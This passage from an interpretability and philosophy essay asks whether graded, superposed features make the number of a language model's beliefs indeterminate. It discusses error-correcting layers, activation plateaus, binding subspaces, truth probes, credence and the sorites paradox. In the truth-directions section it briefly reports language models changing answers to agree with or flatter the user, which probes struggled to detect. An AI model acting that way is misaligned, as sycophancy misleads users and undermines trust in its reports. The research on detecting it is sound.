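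## How networks suppress interference from layer to layer

To test whether a network treats a weak activation as present, researchers can look at how later layers respond to it. This is more direct than relying on the dictionaries they train, which can't settle the question. If later layers respond to a coefficient of 0.1 exactly as they respond to 0, then on the usual account of vehicles the difference doesn't matter, because the network's processing isn't sensitive to it. Something like this is expected on theoretical grounds, because a network that computes with overlapping features has to remove interference before it builds up.

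### Why small errors grow

Suppose a layer has to compute a new feature that is active only when "in French" and "about tennis" are both active. If their coefficients are always 0 or 1, one neuron is enough:

output = ReLU(French + tennis − 1)

A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) from two features outputs 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. But its inputs are readouts of those features, which include interference from other features. If both readouts are too high by 0.1 and only one feature is active, the output is ReLU(1.1 + 0.1 − 1) = 0.2 instead of 0. If the next layer combines two outputs that are each too high by 0.2, the error grows to 0.4, and one layer later to 0.8. In this worst case, an absent feature looks almost fully present after three layers. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) warn in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that without correction the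 error can grow exponentially with depth.

To give a clean yes or no, a layer also needs a gap between the readouts in active and inactive cases. A layer's output changes at a limited rate as its input changes, so if the readouts in the two cases can be arbitrarily close, no layer can turn them into outputs near 1 and near 0. It can still compute a graded version of "and", such as the smaller of the two readouts. The smaller readout is positive exactly when both readouts are, and three ReLU neurons can compute it, so it is a counterexample to Hänni and colleagues' statement that in an example of this kind no layer can make the "and" linearly separable. A network can therefore use graded features, but a long chain of yes-or-no steps needs features that are clearly on or off.

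### Computing with shared neurons

Hänni and colleagues design a layer that computes the "and" of every pair among N on-or-off features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons. Their design shares neurons between pairs:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, followed by ReLU. Its output is then zero unless at least two of its features are active.
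3. To read the "and" of two particular features, average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

If each of 10,000 neurons is connected to any given feature with probability 0.1, about 100 neurons are connected to both members of a given pair. When three features are active and both members of the pair are among them, each of these 100 neurons outputs at least 1. The third feature adds 1 to the output of about ten of them, so the average output is 1.1. If only one member is among the three active features, most of the 100 neurons output 0, but some are also connected to another active feature, and the average is 0.2. If neither member is active, the average is about 0.03.

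The design depends on sparsity. With 100 active features and the same connections, the average would be 10.8 when both members of the pair are active and 9.9 when only one is, so the two cases are much harder to tell apart. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log N, or roughly as √N if the input features overlap. These results describe very large networks. Shi and colleagues point out that the logarithmic factor in the first case is about 25 billion for a million features.

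Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide untrained layer with random weights makes the "and" of every pair of features readable, so a readout that detects "French and tennis" is no evidence that the network uses such a feature. If we counted everything an observer can read, a hundred active features would add 4,950 pairs to the count, whether or not any later layer responds to them.

### Rounding the errors away

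To stop errors from building up, Hänni and colleagues put a correction layer after each layer that computes. The correction layer reads every feature and, for each active one, adds +1 or −1 to a small random set of neurons. Without interference, every neuron's total would be a whole number. The layer then rounds the totals, using steps of this form:

step(x) = 3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

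The step is 0 up to x = 1/3, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 2/3, and stays at 1. Shifted copies of it add up to a staircase with flat stretches around −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which removes any error smaller than 1/3. The next layer's readouts contain some new interference because the directions still overlap.

According to the paper's proof sketch, a network of width m that alternates the two kinds of layer can run a logical circuit with about m^1.5 features at each step, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the number of active features is held fixed. It can do this for very many steps on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

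The design shows that correction is possible in principle, but it would fail in the example with a million features, 100 of them active, in 4,096 dimensions. The connection rate in the proof would link each neuron to about 1,560 features. Each contributes a readout error of about 0.156 with a random sign, so the total error in a neuron would typically be about 6, and rounding removes only errors below 1/3.

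Adler and Shavit (2024) remove the error completely in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They assign each feature a random set of neurons and read the feature by averaging over that set. In a wide enough layer, the average is close to 1 for active features and close to 0 for inactive ones, so a threshold of 1/2 recovers the input exactly. A few steps of bias and ReLU apply this threshold inside the network, and layers can follow one another without error building up. The main construction allows only two active features. Allowing k of them multiplies the width by a factor that grows as k · 2ᵏ, which is about 10³² for 100 active features.

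### Storing features and computing them

Adler and Shavit also prove that a network can compute far fewer features than it can store. Suppose an architecture can compute any list of F pairwise "ands", in any order, depending on its weights. The list has F! possible orders, so the weights must carry about F · log F bits to specify one. A layer with m neurons has m² weights, so if the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, F can be at most of order m²/log m.

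For 4,096 neurons, the limit is about 1.4 million, ignoring constants, whereas a 4,096-dimensional space has room for at least 6 × 10¹⁷ directions with overlaps below 0.2. Shi and colleagues stress that the limit applies to an architecture that must handle every list, and that a network for one particular list can do better. The design by Hänni and colleagues does better because it always computes the same pairs. Even so, the limit is a reason to doubt that trained networks use anything like the exponential number of features the geometry allows.

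### A mechanism inferred from a loss

Trained networks may not use methods similar to those in hand-built designs. Adler and Shavit report that one of their techniques, which sends both inputs of an "and" to the same group of neurons, later appeared in small networks trained by ordinary methods. But researchers can easily misidentify a mechanism, as a dispute over another small network shows.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero. A network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average loss of 0.0833 per active input. The trained network had a lower loss, so it appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended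 less on sparsity than it should.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the better loss to an unintended effect of the architecture. The network encoded its inputs in random, slightly overlapping directions, so the target for each output contained small amounts of the other inputs. The neurons lowered the loss by fitting this mixture. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixture fell back to the level of the simple solution as soon as they continued its training on clean targets.

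*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* returns to the task with clean targets, but penalises the fourth power of each error instead of the square. This heavily penalises ignoring an input, and the network learned all 100 inputs about equally well. The simple solution's loss was about 28 times higher than the network's. The researchers also examined the mechanism and found that each feature had its own group of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to ten to twelve groups. When they moved one feature's activity onto another feature's group of the same size, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every case.

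In this network, the group of neurons that is active identifies the feature, and the strength of their activity represents its amount. The network has only one layer, and the paper leaves open whether deeper networks would develop correction layers.

### Plateaus and stable regions

If a language model corrects errors, small changes to its activation vector should have little effect on its output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, tested this on the smallest GPT-2 model. They took an early activation vector for the last token of a ten-token text and rotated it in random directions without changing its length. The model's predictions for the next token barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions changed as soon as the rotation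 began. Real activations therefore seem to lie on plateaus, regions where small changes barely affect the output.

The effect of a 40° rotation is spread over many features. In the million-feature example, the activation vector has a length of about 10. The rotation would reduce the readouts of active features from 1 to 0.77 and add a random vector of length 6.4, which would change each feature's readout by only about 0.1. Adding a vector of the same length along a single feature's direction would raise that feature's readout by 6.4. A network that removes small errors from each feature could therefore tolerate the rotation but respond strongly to the change along a single feature.

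Heimersheim and Mendel found shorter plateaus when they rotated an activation towards another real activation than when they rotated it in random directions, but they later lost confidence in this result because the choice of baseline may explain much of it. They also caution that the plateaus themselves could have a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces.

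Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for the edges of plateaus in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the activation vector after the first layer with a mixture of two prompts' vectors, moving from one to the other in 50 steps. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the typical output changed little near either end and quickly in between. The change was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while in untrained models it was nearly linear. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

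These edges separate whole inputs. Mixing two unrelated prompts changes hundreds of features at once, so a sudden jump in the output doesn't show that any one feature switched on at a particular level. When the prompts were nearly the same, such as sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output of the smallest Qwen2 model changed almost in proportion to the mixture. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both prompts lie in the same stable region. If so, the model still responds gradually to differences within a region.

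### Comparing features with mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether a network protects individual features from interference. If it does, it should respond more readily to a push along one feature direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the central test on five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

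Nobody knows the true feature directions of these models, so the researchers used three kinds of candidate:

- Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". There were 33, for concepts, natural languages and programming languages.
- Sparse autoencoder directions came from the 33 most active features of a published dictionary.
- MELBO directions come from a search for the directions with the largest effect on a later layer.

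As controls, they used random directions, the main directions of variation among activations (principal components), and average differences between unrelated prompts. They rotated the activation vector at an early layer and recorded how far they had to go before the second-to-last layer changed by a set amount. For each pair of directions, they also tried mixtures in different proportions. Let a and b be the amounts of the two directions in a mixture, each divided by the amount needed when that direction is used alone. They then fitted the exponent p in

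aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

If p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters (once the two directions are on the same scale), and mixtures work as well as pure directions. A response of this kind can't favour more directions than the space has dimensions. As p increases, mixtures become less effective, until at infinite p each direction has its own independent threshold. For an even mixture, a and b both equal 2^(−1/p), so its length is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times that of a pure push. This turns the exponents into effect sizes:

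| Directions | Average p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Unrelated differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |
| Independent thresholds | infinite | – | 41% |

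The difference between contrastive directions and controls is consistent. Across the other models, layers and response measures, the average for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63, and it fell steadily to 2 as the researchers rotated the directions towards random ones. But the effect is small. An even mixture needed only 6% more push, compared with the 41% expected if each feature had its own threshold.

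Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect is probably larger, because their candidates only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions that overlapped with the true ones by about 0.8. That makes a larger effect plausible, but even 3.4 corresponds to only 15% more push. The toy network also has just two layers and on-or-off features, so its numbers may not carry over.

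The researchers also say the plateaus could arise without any correction of separate features, from a general robustness that models learn in training or a tendency to push unusual activations back towards the usual range. In preliminary searches, they also found directions with high p that didn't otherwise behave like features. Heimersheim is an author of all three studies of plateaus and of all three papers in the dispute over compressed computation, so replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

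### A threshold that belongs to the network

The third step of the argument for indeterminacy is that no level of activation marks where a feature becomes present. A network that rounded its features would be a counterexample. In the step function above, values below 1/3 have the same effect as 0, and values above 2/3 have the same effect as 1. The network's weights set these limits, so they don't depend on an observer's choice.

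An undecided range would remain, because a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input. But repeated rounding shrinks that range quickly. If one rounding step leaves values between 1/3 and 2/3 undecided, two leave only those between 4/9 and 5/9, and five leave a range 1/243 wide. Nearly every activation would then be clearly on one side of that range.

The evidence from language models doesn't establish thresholds of this kind. In the 2026 test, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose the level of response for each pair, half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses. Using the same level for all pairs had failed because some directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as others by one measure. The exponent stayed above 2 when they halved or doubled the level. This makes the result more robust, but it doesn't show that any particular level is the one where a feature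 becomes present.

The sharpness of an edge also depends on where one measures it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite earlier work in which plateaus were more pronounced when more layers lay between the change and the measurement. Similarly, Janiak and colleagues found a smoother transition in one model when they intervened after the seventh layer instead of the first. The next layer may therefore respond gradually to a change that has almost no effect on the final output. Different components could also have different thresholds. If one responds to sarcasm above 0.2 and another only above 0.6, a coefficient of 0.4 triggers only the first, and the network has no single threshold for sarcasm.

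Finally, Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their on-or-off model leaves out features whose degree of activation matters. A network that treated such features roughly as a JumpReLU autoencoder does, removing small values and leaving larger ones unchanged, would still have a fairly definite set of active features. But removing small values can lose information, since even the Arabic feature's weakest activations were evidence of Arabic script. If a later layer adds up weak evidence from many features, setting each contribution to zero would make its predictions worse, so training would tend to leave those features without a threshold.

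## From an active feature to an occurrent belief

Even if later layers fixed an exact number of active features, the network need not have that number of beliefs. Step 4 of the argument for indeterminacy treats an occurrent belief as a tokening made up of active features. But active features may not express a proposition, or may express one that the network doesn't take to be true, and in either case they aren't a belief.

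"Paris" is neither true nor false, so nobody can believe it. "Paris is in France" is a proposition, but one can hope or suppose that it is true without believing it. In Chalmers's example, a system that represents "Australians are unsuccessful" might have this as a goal, a belief, or the "if" part of a piece of reasoning, with very different results. Beckmann and Queloz similarly distinguish concepts from facts. A model with features for Michael Jordan and basketball players has two concepts, but it must also connect them to represent the fact that Jordan is a basketball player.

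### Who lives where

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, studied how a model connects concepts. They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 40 layers of 5,120 dimensions, and built probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a model's activations. Their name probe has a direction for each of 60 first names. At each token, it returns the name with the highest readout, or no name if every readout is below a threshold. Similar probes detect 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. The researchers chose the thresholds for accuracy on test texts, so the thresholds are part of the probes, not the model.

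These probes find concepts but don't pair them. According to earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, the activation vector at a person's name also contains a binding vector, which works like a coloured tag. If Greg lives in Peru and Laura lives in Italy, "Greg" and "Peru" carry tags of one colour, and "Laura" and "Italy" carry tags of another.

To find the part of the activation space that holds the tags, Feng and colleagues moved two people's binding vectors to the midpoint between them, and did the same for the two countries. The model then split its answers about where each person lived evenly between the countries. They looked for pairs of small changes, one to the names and one to the countries, that together brought the right answers back, and found that fifty dimensions were enough. When they swapped two names' components in those dimensions, the model swapped its answers about where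 the two people lived. Swapping components in random sets of dimensions didn't have this effect.

An inner product in this binding subspace measures how similar two tokens' tags are. The full method assigns each country, food and occupation to the name with the most similar tag. On simple texts that stated six facts about two people, it recovered exactly those six facts 97% of the time, compared with 55% for short stories and 26% for Spanish translations of the stories. Most errors were small. In the stories, facts in both the decoded and the correct list made up 90% of the facts in either.

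On the simple texts, this overlap was 99%, but it fell to 33% when Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one. Guessing how the concepts pair up would also give 33%. If the method finds every concept but pairs only half of the six facts correctly, three facts are in both lists and nine are in at least one. So with the random subspace, the method recovered the propositions no better than chance, even though its list of active concepts was almost perfect.

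### Three people and nine propositions

Consider the text "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy. Kevin lives in Japan." Three names and three countries give nine candidate propositions about who lives where, and the text asserts three of them. Suppose that all six concepts are fully active and that the similarities between tags are as follows. (The numbers are invented, and 1 is a perfect match.)

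| | Peru | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Laura | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Kevin | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Five propositions count as bound at a threshold of 0.5, three at 0.65 and two at 0.75. Assigning each country to its best match also gives three, but that method returns one proposition for each country it detects, however weak the match is.

Feng and colleagues found something like this blur in a text about these three people, where the measured similarities did not clearly separate the second pair from the third. But swapping the second and third people's binding information still changed the model's answers as expected, so the model distinguished the two pairs. The researchers suspect that some of their 50 dimensions have nothing to do with binding. If so, the blur is a measurement error, like the cross-talk in a feature's readout.

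The model's own binding can also be a matter of degree. At the midpoint between two tags, the model had no preference between the two countries, and positions vary continuously between that point and a firm match. Experimenters created this midpoint, but stereotypes may have a similar effect in ordinary use. The method paired occupations with genders less accurately when a text contradicted gender stereotypes about occupations than when it followed them. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects how the model binds the facts, as well as how it answers questions about them. Graded binding is therefore a second source of vagueness in the number of beliefs, and it could arise even if the directions for all the names and countries were at right angles to one another.

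It is also unclear when a bound proposition is active. One part of "Greg lives in Peru" is in the activation vector at "Greg" and the other is in the vector at "Peru", so a count of features at either token would miss it. When someone asks where Greg lives, the model retrieves Greg's tag at around layer 15 and uses it to look up the country at around layer 30. If the text states three such facts, the model may never put together the other two. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about objects in boxes to test whether the activations at the last token contained the location of every object or only the contents of the box being asked about. The activations did not consistently contain every location. If a belief is occurrent only while the model is using it, a text that states three facts may produce only one occurrent belief at a time.

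Newer work supports the existence of binding subspaces but makes them look less simple. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes one that kept its overall structure when the researchers removed or shuffled parts of the text. The subspace's position in activation space varied between texts, so a method for reading it that works on one text may need adjusting for the next.

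### The board inside an Othello model

Before anyone decoded propositions in this way, researchers had found states that track a situation. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) showed that a linear readout of such states in two models, BART and T5, could recover the current properties and relations of the things a text describes. Editing these states predictably changed the text the models produced.

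The best-known case is a model that Kenneth Li and others trained on the board game Othello in 2022. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) uses it as a case study. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a picture of the board, but the model learned to suggest legal moves. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%.

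Accurate probes don't prove that the model represents the board because, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the activations might record only the moves, and a powerful probe could compute the board from them. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by editing the activations so that a black square reads as white, then checking whether the model's suggested moves change to suit the altered board. If they do, the model is using the state that the probe found. Goldstein and Levinstein take the results of such experiments as good evidence that these states help cause the model's output.

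It is still unclear how many beliefs such a model would have. Othello starts with four discs and each move adds one, so after seven moves there are 11 discs and 53 empty squares. The probes give 64 results because the researchers tested 64 squares. The model might have a separate state for each square, or it might represent only the 11 discs and treat every other square as empty by default. The probes could classify the empty squares correctly in either case.

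### Directions for true and false

Probes for countries or squares identify what a model represents, but not whether it takes a proposition to be true. Truth directions are more relevant to that question. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported directions that separate true statements from false ones, including on topics the directions were not derived from. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether the wording of the statements could explain this. On most of the datasets, wording alone predicted truth little better than chance, so the directions must capture more than wording.

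Early results were fragile. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe testing Azaria and Mitchell's probe. Its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) traced this failure through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. In these layers, the strongest truth-related direction reverses when the sentence contains "not". By the middle layers, a more general direction dominated, and probes trained on the same sentences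 worked on both kinds.

Other changes had large effects too. For simple facts, asking the model whether a statement was correct produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the one for the bare statement. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was there, but in a different direction.

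*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured separate truth directions for different categories of statement in fourteen small models. The relative arrangement of these directions was similar between the two models in each of the 91 pairs.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and specialised truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical) worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. Training on all the kinds of data together produced directions that worked on all of them.

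The researchers then tested which directions a smaller Llama model uses to answer 1,024 factual questions. Pushing the activations along specialised directions raised the log odds of the right answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, which would turn odds of 4 to 1 into 4.2 to 1. Pushing along the general direction lowered the log odds by 0.07. So the direction that was best for reading truth across domains did not help the model to answer. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may just be a sum of the specialised directions, and that the model uses those instead. But the test covered only factual questions, and the general direction also reflected whether the model was flattering the user.

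A truth direction doesn't identify the proposition the model takes to be true. Poulis and colleagues read the activations at the end of each statement, including statements that combine two facts, such as "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany". The probe gives one readout for the whole statement, but the model may have evaluated each half earlier. One active truth feature could therefore accompany one belief, about the whole statement, or three, about the whole statement and each of its halves.

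### Four conditions on a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating a representation in a language model as a belief:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and survives rephrasing. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France.
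- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in a role appropriate for belief, to decide what to output.

All four conditions come in degrees, and none is enough alone. Accuracy on a set of simple facts doesn't single out truth, because other properties, such as being true and easy to check online, can coincide with it on those facts, and many properties other than truth are also coherent. Use isn't sufficient either. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the conditions to representations of emotion in language models and finds the strongest evidence for use. Accuracy has no direct equivalent for emotions, because an emotion representation doesn't get a fact right in the way a belief does.

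Suppose a feature that helps express a false proposition is inactive, but cross-talk gives it a readout of 0.3. In the example with a million features, 27,400 inactive features had readouts at least this high. Random cross-talk is as likely to favour a false proposition as a true one, so it does badly on accuracy. It also does badly on coherence, because it varies with whatever else the text is about, and the same proposition would get one readout in an article about tennis and another in a recipe. Constructive interference does better, since a raised readout for "Christmas" in a text about December is some evidence of Christmas.

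But accuracy and uniformity concern a type of representation over many inputs. A type can satisfy both and still have a misleading readout on one occasion, just as a reliable thermometer can give one bad reading. Use is the most important condition for deciding whether a faint activation is a belief on a particular occasion.

The usual test of whether a model uses a feature is an intervention like the one on the Othello model, but this test can mislead when features overlap heavily. In the earlier toy case, the activation vector for an earnest French article about tennis was (2, 1), with a sarcasm readout of 2. Removing the sarcasm component leaves (0.8, −0.6), which lowers the French readout from 2 to 0.8 and the tennis readout from 1 to −0.6. If the model then behaved differently, an experimenter might conclude that it had believed the article to be sarcastic, when the damage to the other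 two features was responsible. In 4,096 dimensions, removing a readout of 0.3 typically changes any other feature's readout by only about 0.005, so these side effects confound the test much less.

If removing the faint activity makes no difference, the model wasn't using it, and there is no reason to count it as a belief. If removing it does make a difference, the source of the activity doesn't matter, because a later layer that reads only this direction responds to cross-talk and signal in the same way. If the model then treats the earnest article as sarcastic, for example by explaining the joke, it is more natural to credit it with a false belief than with none. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for such errors in their conditions. They consider the philosopher Harding's separate requirement, that a representation must be able to misrepresent, redundant for their purposes, because any representation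 of truth could give a claim the wrong truth value.

An activation produced by interference can therefore be a belief, but most such activations almost certainly are not. A model that acted on 27,400 false readings alongside 100 true ones could hardly predict text well. To be a belief, an activation must affect the output in the way a belief with that content would, so a slight effect alone isn't enough.

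Behavioural evidence can't show which activations pass this test. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined models in kidney disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. It concludes that attributing beliefs helps to predict what highly capable models do in such settings. This supports attributing beliefs to the model as a whole, but doesn't show how many separate states produce its behaviour.

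### Strength and confidence

The strength of a tokening is how much of a state is present in the activations, while a credence is part of what the state represents. A faint activation is therefore not necessarily a weak belief. A network could fully token a state that represents a 30% chance of rain, or faintly token one that represents rain as certain.

A simple scheme shows how a network could keep the two apart. Suppose it has one direction for "rain" and another, at right angles, for "no rain", and that it divides its activity between them in proportion to its credence p. If s is the total activity, then

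activation vector = s × (p, 1 − p)

A strong state with a credence of 0.3 might have s = 10, which gives (3, 7), while a faint state with a credence of 1 might have s = 1, which gives (1, 0). The less confident state then has the higher readout for "rain". To recover the credence, a later layer has to divide the "rain" readout by the sum of the two readouts.

In this scheme, interference distorts credence more in faint states than in strong ones. If interference adds 0.5 to both readouts, the strong state becomes (3.5, 7.5) and its credence rises only from 0.30 to 0.32. The faint state becomes (1.5, 0.5), and its credence falls from 1 to 0.75. Nobody has shown that language models use this scheme, but the example shows that one number can't in general represent both a state's strength and its credence.

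Truth probes often turn a readout into a number that looks like a credence. Poulis and colleagues multiply the activations by a learned vector w and apply the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The result depends on the length of w, which comes from training the probe. If an activation has a readout of 2 along the truth direction, a vector of length 0.5 gives a probability of 73% and one of length 2 gives 98%, even though the model is in the same state. The probability is the probe's estimate that the statement is true, and showing that it is also the model's credence requires further evidence.

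Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing whether a candidate for credence scores well under a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to someone who reports their real credence. One such rule, the Brier score, gives a report of x a score of 1 − (1 − x)² if the statement is true and 1 − x² if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.3 expects a score of 0.79 from reporting 0.3, but only 0.75 from reporting 0.1 and 0.43 from reporting 0.9. A readout that mainly measured how prominent rain was in the text would tend to score badly.

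Credences should also fit together. For example, the credences for rain and for no rain should add up to 1. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' measured degrees of belief are seldom exactly coherent but usually need only modest adjustments to become so. This makes it reasonable to describe models in terms of credence, at least for the simple factual statements in the study.

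For some features, activation strength may still represent confidence. A weak activation could then be a complete tokening of a low credence, and its weakness would be no reason to call the state partly present. It would also be odd to count that state as a belief in the proposition, since someone who gives rain a 30% chance doesn't believe it will rain.

### Two different counts

Active features can easily outnumber beliefs. If a puzzle lists the names Greg, Laura and Kevin and the countries Peru, Italy and Japan but gives no clues, it activates six concepts without giving the model any reason to believe that any of the three people lives in a particular country. Many of the features active on a token may also represent properties such as language or style, which need not be part of any proposition the model takes to be true.

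Beliefs can also outnumber features. If a text says that Greg, Laura and Kevin have each visited the same three countries, it involves seven concepts (three people, three countries and visiting) but nine propositions about who has visited where. With ten people and ten countries, there would be 21 concepts and 100 propositions. The model might represent each proposition separately or represent only the general one, that everyone has visited every country. The same concepts would be active in both cases.

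The number of active features can be definite when the number of bound propositions isn't, or the other way round. In the table of tags, each of the six concepts was fully active, but the number of bound propositions was two, three or five depending on the threshold. In another network, thousands of features might be close to the threshold for being active without affecting what the network treated as true, while exactly three propositions were firmly bound and in use. Graded features therefore make the number of beliefs indeterminate only if they also make the states that the network uses as beliefs graded.

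## When a partly active state is present, and how many there are

Suppose that some of the states a network uses as beliefs vary in strength, so that "Greg lives in Peru" affects its answers strongly on one input and weakly on another. The third step of the argument for indeterminacy is that no level of activation marks the point where such a state becomes present. This resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about vague words, and the resemblance shows that the step needs to be stated more carefully.

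### Turning the strength down

Measure a feature's strength on a scale from 0, where none of its direction is in the activation vector, to 1, its full strength. The paradox then runs as follows:

- A feature at 1 is present.
- If a feature at 1 is present, so is a feature at 0.999.
- If a feature at 0.999 is present, so is a feature at 0.998.
- And so on, down to: if a feature at 0.001 is present, so is a feature at 0.
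- Therefore, a feature at 0 is present.

Each of the thousand "if" premises seems true, but the conclusion is false, because a feature at 0 adds nothing to the activation vector. The same reasoning, applied upward from 0, leads to the conclusion that a feature at full strength is absent. The sorites paradox takes its name from *soros*, the Greek for "heap", because the classic version adds grains of wheat one at a time to reach the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument needs a series of values along a dimension that determines whether the word applies. Neighbouring values must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first value and false of the last.

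The "if" premises express what the philosopher Crispin Wright called tolerance, the idea that a small enough change never affects whether a word applies. Since tolerance leads to a false conclusion, most philosophers reject it, and a defender of indeterminacy shouldn't rely on it. If a feature is present at 1 and absent at 0, classical logic implies that the series contains a last value at which it is present. The third step of the argument needs only the weaker claim that no particular value, such as 0.412, is determinately the last one.

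Even the weaker claim fails if "present" means only that the coefficient isn't zero, as in *Model Directions, Not Words*. The last value in the series at which a feature is present is then 0.001, the smallest above zero. This definition is precise, but it counts the weakest active feature the same as the strongest. It also doesn't settle the number of beliefs, because a weakly active feature that doesn't affect any later layer isn't a belief.

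The claim may also be true without affecting the count, if strengths in the middle of the scale never occur. In the example with a million features, every coefficient was 0 or 1, so the count would be exactly 100 even if "present" were as vague as "heap". Similarly, a builder's yard with three tall piles of gravel and a few stray stones contains exactly three heaps.

A boundary could also come from the network itself, if later layers respond to every strength below some level the same way they respond to zero. The plateaus that researchers have found don't yet establish such a level for individual features.

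For some features, lowering the strength may change what the network represents without making the state any less present. Shea, in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, discusses families of representations in which similar vehicles carry similar contents, such as neural firing rates that represent the number of items. If a rate of 60 represents six items and a rate of 30 represents three, a rate of 30 is a complete representation of three, not a half-present representation of six. A feature's strength could represent loudness in the same way, and a strength of zero might then represent silence.

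### Tests for a sharp tokening

In the 1960s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what distinguishes a notation, such as the alphabet, from other systems of marks, such as painting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* gives his two requirements for the marks themselves. Disjointness requires that no mark belong to more than one character, and finite differentiation requires that it always be possible in principle to determine which character a mark belongs to. For a feature, the characters would be "present" and "absent", and the marks would be its possible strengths.

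A sharp threshold guarantees disjointness but not finite differentiation. *The Analog/Digital Distinction* (Harnad, 1986), a post to an online discussion group, relays an example from Anders Weinstein in which a language has two characters, one for straight marks up to an inch long and one for longer marks. Every mark belongs to exactly one character, but however precisely we measure, some marks will be too close to an inch for us to classify. A rule that a feature is present at 0.4 or above has the same problem if strengths vary continuously.

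Activations on a digital computer don't quite vary continuously. Language models commonly store them as 16-bit numbers, which have at most 65,536 possible values, so a program with a fixed decoder can always determine which side of 0.4 a feature is on. But it could do the same for 0.41 or any other threshold, so a network's passing Goodman's test in this way is no reason to prefer one threshold to another.

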